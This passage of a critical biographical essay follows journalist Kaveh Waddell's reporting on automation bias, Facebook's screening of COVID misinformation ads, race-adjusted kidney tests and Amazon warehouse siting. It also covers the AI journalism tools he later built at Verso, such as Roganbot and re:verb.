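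This is one of the few places in his Axios work where Waddell states a position and gives his reasons. His argument works well for political fakes, whether crude edits or AI forgeries, because a false video can reach most of its audience before anyone checks it, and only the platform can slow its spread in that time. It fits the other 96% less well, because fact-checking does little for a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video. Viewers may know it's fake, and she suffers anyway. She needs the platform to take the video down, and Franks's criticism of legal immunity is more relevant to that. Waddell later tested the platforms' controls on misinformation himself at Consumer Reports.

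### Trusting machines too much

The same October issue led with "In AI we trust — too much", Waddell's main article on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Waddell argued that an overworked or overly trusting person can end up approving whatever the machine recommends, even though officials and doctors often defend AI advice by saying that a person makes the final decision. Psychologists first studied the problem in aircraft cockpits, and Waddell thought it could get much worse as institutions used AI for medical care, prison sentences and weapons. He partly blamed "overeager marketing departments" and wrote that AI is "just fancy math", which gives wrong answers if people feed it wrong inputs.

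His medical evidence came from Matthew Lungren, a Stanford researcher, who told him that in a forthcoming study Stanford physicians had followed an AI model's advice "even when it was pretty clearly wrong in some cases". Waddell gave neither the study's title nor any numbers. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a study of pathologists classifying liver cancer published the following February, measured the same effect, though it may not be the study Lungren meant. The model's help multiplied pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by about 4.3 when the model was right, and cut them to about a quarter when it was wrong. For a pathologist who gets 80% of cases right alone (odds of four to one), good advice would raise that to about 94% and bad advice would cut it to about 50%. Experienced pathologists were affected as well as beginners.

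Waddell's courtroom example was "a recent Harvard experiment" whose description matches Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*. They recruited 554 people online and showed each of them profiles of 25 real criminal defendants. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. One group saw only the profile, while the other also saw an algorithm's estimate, which did not use race. Because both groups judged defendants from the same pool of 500, Green and Chen could measure how far the algorithm moved people's estimates:

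influence = (average estimate with the algorithm − average estimate without it) ÷ (algorithm's estimate − average estimate without it)

A score of 0 means people ignored the algorithm, and 1 means they adopted its figure. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own, its influence score was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. So if the algorithm put the risk ten points higher, people raised their estimates by roughly seven points for a Black defendant and five for a white one. Participants also went above the algorithm's figure for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. Much of this second gap arose because participants added weight for prior arrests and convictions that the algorithm had already counted.

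Waddell summarised the racial result correctly, but the experiment doesn't fit his headline very well. People who saw the algorithm's estimates were more accurate than people who didn't. The algorithm alone was more accurate than either group, so participants would have done better, on average, by trusting it more. Green and Chen also stressed that the participants were ordinary people working online, not judges. The experiment is better evidence that people trust algorithms unevenly than that they trust them too much.

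Waddell reported that telling people how confident the algorithm is could remedy this. Lungren said the Stanford physicians made fewer mistakes when they saw an accuracy estimate next to the recommendation. Green and Chen's results suggest why people might need an estimate. Their participants couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. But an estimate only helps if it is low when the algorithm is wrong, because a high one could make the mistake even harder to reject.

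Waddell also suggested that future machines might show their work when a user seemed too trusting. But explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education.

Experience doesn't solve the problem either. Another 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, so according to the review, these figures shouldn't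 be applied directly to hospitals.

AI can still help doctors make better diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised simulation, found that physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without it. A system that improves the average result can still mislead doctors in particular cases, and Waddell's article dealt almost entirely with those cases.

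### When human-level AI would arrive

In the Axios issue of 27 November 2018, Waddell reported on Martin Ford's interviews with almost two dozen leading AI researchers for the book *Architects of Intelligence*. Ford found that they disagreed about nearly everything, including when machines would match human intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, predicted 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by then and thought human-level intelligence might arrive by 2200.

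Kurzweil believed progress would be exponential and accused his colleagues of "engineer's pessimism". Few of the others thought that deep learning, the pattern-finding technique behind the boom, would be enough on its own. Many agreed that a promising next step was unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns without people labelling its examples. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, pointed out that engineers teach a computer what a coffee mug is by showing it thousands of them, which no parent does for a child.

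Waddell took the disagreement as a sign of how far the field of AI "has to go". That doesn't follow, because experts can disagree about how far away something is even when it is close. Three months later he wrote about GPT-2, which had learned from ordinary, unlabeled internet text.

Kurzweil's date is more than two years away, but Brooks's forecast about a mouse already looks poor. AI can now help physicians make better diagnoses, and unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed weaknesses in the mathematics behind internet security.

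## Investigating algorithms at Consumer Reports and building AI tools at Verso

In October 2019 Waddell argued that social media platforms were the first line of defence against forgeries. Six months later he tested how well Facebook screened its advertisements by submitting some he had written to break its rules. At Axios he would probably have asked researchers about the screening instead. The biography under his Consumer Reports articles dates his time there from 2020 to 2023, so the test came in his first few months.

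### False advertisements on Facebook

Facebook reviews paid ads before they appear, unlike most ordinary posts. In April 2020, Waddell created a Facebook account and a page for an invented group, the Self Preservation Society, as he explained in Consumer Reports' *Facebook Approved Ads with Coronavirus Misinformation*. He then wrote seven ads. According to UCLA, where he interviewed a specialist in content moderation, their claims included that Covid-19 was a hoax, that social distancing made no difference and that people should drink small doses of bleach. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president for global affairs, had recently said the company wouldn't allow messages about drinking bleach or against social distancing, so its rules on both were clear.

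Facebook approved all seven, though it first rejected one solely because its picture showed a kind of face mask that it had banned advertisers from selling. Waddell replaced the picture with a very similar one and the advertisement passed. The advertisements stayed scheduled for a week, but he never let any run. After Consumer Reports contacted Facebook, the company disabled his account and confirmed that all seven broke its policies, without specifying which policies. A spokesperson said Facebook had removed millions of advertisements and listings that violated its Covid-19 rules and was always working to improve. The Markup's *Want to Find a Misinformed Public?* (2020) cited the test later that month as evidence that Facebook was enforcing those rules badly.

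Facebook relied mainly on software to screen advertisements, and used people mostly to label examples to train it. The pandemic had made the company even more dependent on the software, because only a "few thousand" of its reported 15,000 reviewers could work from home. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told Waddell that a program could easily flag every advertisement containing a word like "coronavirus" for a person to read. The suggestion was sensible, but Facebook was short of reviewers to carry it out.

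Waddell rightly called his evidence "anecdotal". All seven advertisements came from one account at an unusual moment, so they can't show how often Facebook missed such claims. Even if its software normally stopped a third of such advertisements, all seven would get through about 6% of the time. He also thought Facebook would probably have removed the advertisements eventually if they had run. But even a few approvals were enough to show that blatant falsehoods could pass a review meant to stop them.

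That August he compared the written rules of several platforms in *Social Media Misinformation Policies* (2020), with graphics by Andy Bergmann. Bill Fitzgerald, a researcher in Consumer Reports' Digital Lab, told him the rules were often "confusing, unclear, or contradictory".

### Race in a kidney test

Waddell's next big subject was a medical formula that anyone could read. When he wrote about credit scores in 2016, he worried that a lender's software could pick up race indirectly, from an applicant's friends. Many medical algorithms, by contrast, used race openly. For *Medical Algorithms Have a Race Problem*, published by Consumer Reports in September 2020, he relied on doctors, medical students, published research and one patient's results rather than running his own test. He had worked in much the same way at Axios, but with far less space.

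The main example was the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. It is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with the patient's age and sex. A low score means the kidneys are working badly. Sixty is the threshold for normal function, and a patient needs a score of 20 or below to join the American waiting list for a kidney from a deceased donor. The common formulas then added a last step for Black patients:

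reported GFR = GFR estimated from creatinine, age and sex × race factor

Suppose a Black patient and a white patient both score 18 before this step. The white patient's score stays at 18, which is low enough for the list. A formula from 2009 multiplied Black patients' scores by 1.159, so the Black patient's score becomes about 20.9, which is too high. The Black patient would have to wait until the unadjusted score fell to about 17.3.

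Waddell's article began with the case of a Black patient whom Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, called Eli. His laboratory used an older formula with a factor of 1.212, and reported a GFR of 20 "if not African American" and 24 "if African American". Grubbs ordered a more elaborate test, which used urine collected over 24 hours and had no race adjustment. The result was 20, and Eli got onto the list. His case shows how the adjustment could keep a patient off the list if his doctor didn't question it, but not whether the adjustment was accurate for Black patients on average, as its defenders claimed.

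The factor came from a 1999 study with 1,304 white participants and 197 Black ones. The Black participants had somewhat more creatinine in their blood than white participants whose kidneys were filtering at the same rate, so the researchers raised Black patients' scores to compensate. A larger study in 2009 found a smaller gap. Nobody knew what caused the gap. An earlier formula, from 1973, was based on 249 white men, according to Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?*.

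Neil Powe, chief of medicine at the hospital where Grubbs treated Eli, argued that the adjustment made the estimate more accurate and that removing it could hurt Black patients. If their kidneys looked worse than they were, doctors might deny them chemotherapy or adequate pain medication, and they could miss clinical trials or pay more for life insurance. Lesley Inker of Tufts University, who helped develop the formulas, called the adjusted figure "the best guess I've got" for patients with Black ancestry. She stressed that it was only a first test and that doctors should do more when the stakes were high.

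Critics replied that race is a loose social category, and that a laboratory can't sensibly infer a person's kidney function from it. Both sides had a point about harm, because an estimate that is too high delays treatment and one that is too low can lead to the wrong treatment. But Inker's safeguard depended on doctors ordering the second test. Nwamaka Eneanya, a kidney specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Waddell that a relative of hers had lost several years on the waiting list "because of this one number".

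The effect of race adjustments also varied between algorithms. One formula made Black patients with abdominal pain seem less likely to have kidney stones, so doctors had less reason to test them. Another made vaginal birth after a caesarean look more dangerous for Black and Hispanic women, which could push them towards another caesarean.

Several hospitals had already dropped the kidney adjustment before Waddell's article appeared. The University of Washington stopped using it on 1 June 2020, after an internal analysis of past patients found that the change would cause no significant rise in diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black patients. This finding offered some reassurance about the overdiagnosis Powe feared. Waddell reported in Consumer Reports' *Race-Based Kidney Tests Should End* that the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology had said in early 2021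 that doctors shouldn't use the race-based formulas. He cited a study of more than 56,000 Boston-area patients, which found that removing the adjustment would have moved a third of Black patients into a more severe category of the disease. The two organizations helped develop a race-free formula in 2021, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

The new formula seems to have changed less than many people hoped. Stanford's health system adopted it on 1 December 2021, and researchers then examined the records of more than 547,000 adults from before and after the switch. Referrals and visits to kidney specialists didn't change, for Black patients or anyone else, according to Stanford FSI's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*. The researchers thought income, insurance and access to care were probably more important. Their result is weaker evidence about the transplant list, where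 a point or two can decide whether a patient meets the fixed cutoff. In October 2025, The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* still covered people who had more trouble getting on the list because of the old formula.

### Where Amazon builds its warehouses

In December 2021, Consumer Reports published Waddell's largest investigation, *When Amazon Expands, These Communities Pay the Price*, which was about Amazon's buildings rather than its software. Consumer Reports worked with the Guardian on the reporting in Chicago and the Los Angeles area, and with Sacoby Wilson, an environmental health researcher at the University of Maryland, on the analysis.

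Amazon wouldn't provide a list of its sites, so Consumer Reports licensed one from MWPVL International, a logistics consultancy. For each warehouse, the team used a government mapping tool to estimate who lived within one mile. It then compared those residents with the population of each census block group, a small neighbourhood unit, in the same metropolitan area. Sixty-nine percent of the warehouses had a larger share of people of colour nearby than the median neighbourhood, and 57% had a larger share of low-income people.

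If Amazon had placed its warehouses at random, about half would have been in areas above the median. By that benchmark, the racial gap is large and the income gap fairly small. The 50% benchmark is rough, because a circle two miles across can include many block groups, and a few with very high shares of people of colour could pull the circle's average above the median.

Amazon's shops had the opposite pattern. On average, people of colour made up 37% of residents near its retail sites, including Whole Foods supermarkets, compared with more than half near its warehouses. Wilson called the combination "a form of environmental racism", because the people living with the lorry traffic didn't get their fair share of the shops.

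Consumer Reports (2021) said in its methods note that it wanted to compare each site with "Amazon's other options in the area". But many of the neighbourhoods in the comparison weren't realistic options, because a company can't usually put a warehouse on a residential street. Quinta Warren, who worked on sustainability policy at Consumer Reports, acknowledged in the article that Amazon might simply be choosing cheap land zoned for industry, but argued that it was still taking advantage of the racist policies that had segregated American cities. The numbers fit her explanation, but they can't distinguish the effects of Amazon's decisions from those of earlier planners' decisions. The team also didn't run the same analysis for Walmart or Target, so it couldn't tell whether Amazon's sites were unusual for the industry.

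The population figures covered 2014 to 2018, before many of the warehouses existed. Amazon opened nearly 300 sites in 2020 alone. For those newer sites, the figures are useful because they describe the people who lived there before Amazon arrived. The traffic figures, from 2017, are less useful because they also predate many of the warehouses. They show that more than two-thirds of the warehouses were in areas with heavier traffic than most of their surroundings, but not how much of that traffic Amazon added. The team also left out about 150 warehouses, 17% of the total, that had fewer than 500 people living within a mile.

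Interviews filled some of these gaps. In Fontana, California, Brian Kolde blamed lorries from a 680,000-square-foot warehouse around the corner for cracks in his house and his children's poor sleep. Waddell also reported that Eastvale, a small city nearby that had offered Amazon no tax breaks, expected at least $24 million a year in sales tax from the company, more than the city's annual operating budget.

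Amazon declined interviews and didn't answer the questions in detail. Its spokesperson, Maria Boschetti, said the company was committed to being "a good community partner" and considered disadvantaged neighbourhoods when deciding where to send its electric vans. The vans wouldn't replace the heavy lorries many residents complained about, and Amazon had ordered only ten electric lorries.

Consumer Reports also campaigned on the findings. In a petition, *Electrify entire fleet; monitor and fix pollution around warehouses* (2021), it urged Amazon to electrify its lorries, measure pollution and consult residents before moving in. Waddell's article quoted two of its policy staff. The investigation and the campaign therefore came from the same organisation, but Consumer Reports published its method in enough detail for others to check.

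The first investigation had no measurements of pollution beside the warehouses, because nobody was collecting them systematically. Waddell's team tried to collect some in a follow-up in Red Hook, Brooklyn, where Amazon had two warehouses. The team set up traffic, noise and air sensors and recorded particle pollution at levels that the Environmental Protection Agency would consider concerning for people with conditions such as asthma, according to KOAA's *Investigation weighs the impacts of e-commerce warehouses in neighborhoods*. The sensors alone could not show how much of the pollution came from Amazon. In Consumer Reports' *New Investigation Shines a Light on Massive Amazon Warehouses*, a New York legislator used the findings to promote the Clean Deliveries Act, a bill that would require plans to cut emissions from very large warehouses.

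### Verso's products and training

Waddell, who had investigated software mainly as an outsider, now makes it at Verso, which he founded with Patrick Swanson. Their first product, Verso Playground, is a browser extension that turns a published article into alternative headlines, a TikTok script or a podcast with two synthetic hosts. In Verso's *A playground is all you need* (2024), they wrote that starting from a published article "significantly minimizes" the risk that AI will invent facts. Giving the model a text to work from should help, but it can still misstate the article while rewriting it. They also said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written all the code, which they reviewed and tested. Users now pay for Playground with credits, according to the Chrome Web Store's *Verso Playground*.

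Verso developed the AI Media Academy, a course in Vienna, with the Austrian journalism school FJUM. Seventeen journalists, most of whom had never written code, took part in spring 2025. They learned how language models work and where they fail before building something themselves. One participant, Evgenia Karp, worked with a colleague to automate the sorting of nearly 5,000 articles for a magazine's new website. Another built a script that summarised the AI newsletters in her inbox. Verso declared the approach a success in *We let journalists have fun with AI. They started building solutions*. The projects suggest that beginners can build useful things with AI, but Verso chose the examples itself and didn't report how accurate the tools were or how many people kept using them.

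The Google News Initiative supports the leadership programme that Verso began running with WAN-IFRA in April 2026, including by providing training on Google's own AI products, according to WAN-IFRA (2026). WAN-IFRA's *Meet the NextGen AI Leaders in news media* (2026) lists newsroom managers from Tanzania, Nigeria, Germany and France among the programme's first participants.

Waddell now sells AI services to the kind of organisations he used to work for, including Axios. He therefore has a financial interest in persuading newsrooms that AI can help them. Verso's posts often end by inviting readers to get in touch, but they also describe technical problems in more detail than most advertising would.

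### From podcast audio to a story lead

In November 2024, three weeks after Donald Trump won re-election, Waddell and Swanson announced a tool for following *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the world's biggest podcast. Trump's interview with Rogan had more than 50 million views on YouTube. In Verso's *Keeping up with Joe Rogan*, they argued that journalists covered that episode but ignored most of the others, even though a claim made on the podcast could spread to other shows and shape what millions of people believed. They called this a "huge media blind spot" and said "we urgently need better tools to follow how ideas spread". They also asked for collaborators and money to expand the project.

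Verso uses the tool, called Roganbot, only for internal research. Roganbot downloads an episode, and a transcription service turns the audio into timestamped text. Claude then helps identify the speakers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a summary of the whole conversation, which serves as an outline for the detailed analysis. The program next divides the transcript into smaller pieces and searches each one for the main topics, striking quotations, controversial statements and claims that someone could check. Finally, it sends a report to Verso's Slack channel, where reporters can treat the claims as unverified story leads. If a guest has said that a vaccine causes an illness, for example, a reporter can click through to the exact moment in the video, listen to the context and call a specialist.

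Errors can occur at almost every step. The transcription service might get the vaccine's name wrong. The program might attribute the guest's claim to Rogan, and Verso admitted that labelling speakers had been "particularly tricky". Splitting up the transcript can separate a claim from a joke that explains it or from a later correction. A careful reporter can catch these mistakes by listening to the recording.

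Omissions are much harder to catch, because a claim the program failed to flag has no link to click. A busy reporter might assume that a short report means an uneventful episode, which is a version of the automation bias Waddell had written about at Axios. The only sure remedy is to listen to some whole episodes and compare them with the reports, which would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

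Roganbot also follows only one show, so it can find an idea on Rogan's podcast but can't trace where that idea goes next. Verso said a full system would need to cover dozens or even hundreds of shows. *How the New York Times uses a custom AI tool* describes a similar system that the Times built for its own journalists, which emails them a report on the main talking points every morning.

In April 2025 Verso released re:verb, which it built with Andrew McGill. The tool emails subscribers short summaries of new podcast episodes to help them decide what to listen to. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could process sound directly, so it didn't need a transcript, and each episode cost about 15 cents. But Gemini sometimes missed important details in the middle of long recordings, so Verso had it take notes on 20-minute pieces first, then write the newsletter using both the notes and the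 whole recording.

Verso's *We built an AI tool for our podcast obssession* also reports that Gemini tended to adopt the voice, and even the point of view, of the podcast it was summarising. That would be a minor problem in a listening guide but a serious one in a tool for tracking conspiracy theories, because the summary could repeat a guest's claim as fact. The newsletter also links to a podcast's list of episodes rather than to the exact moment of each remark, so its readers can't check a detail as easily as Roganbot's users can.

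Verso had suggested in 2024 that local reporters could use the same approach to watch their city governments and police forces. The programme for Waddell's workshop at the Hacks/Hackers summit in May 2026 listed a demonstration of a real-time police-scanner monitor. Such a tool is attractive because police radio never stops and few newsrooms can pay someone to listen all day. But police radio is a harder source than a podcast, because the sound can be poor, officers use codes, and a reporter chasing breaking news has little time to check. Even a perfect transcript would contain only what officers and dispatchers believed at that moment, and some of it would turn out to be wrong.
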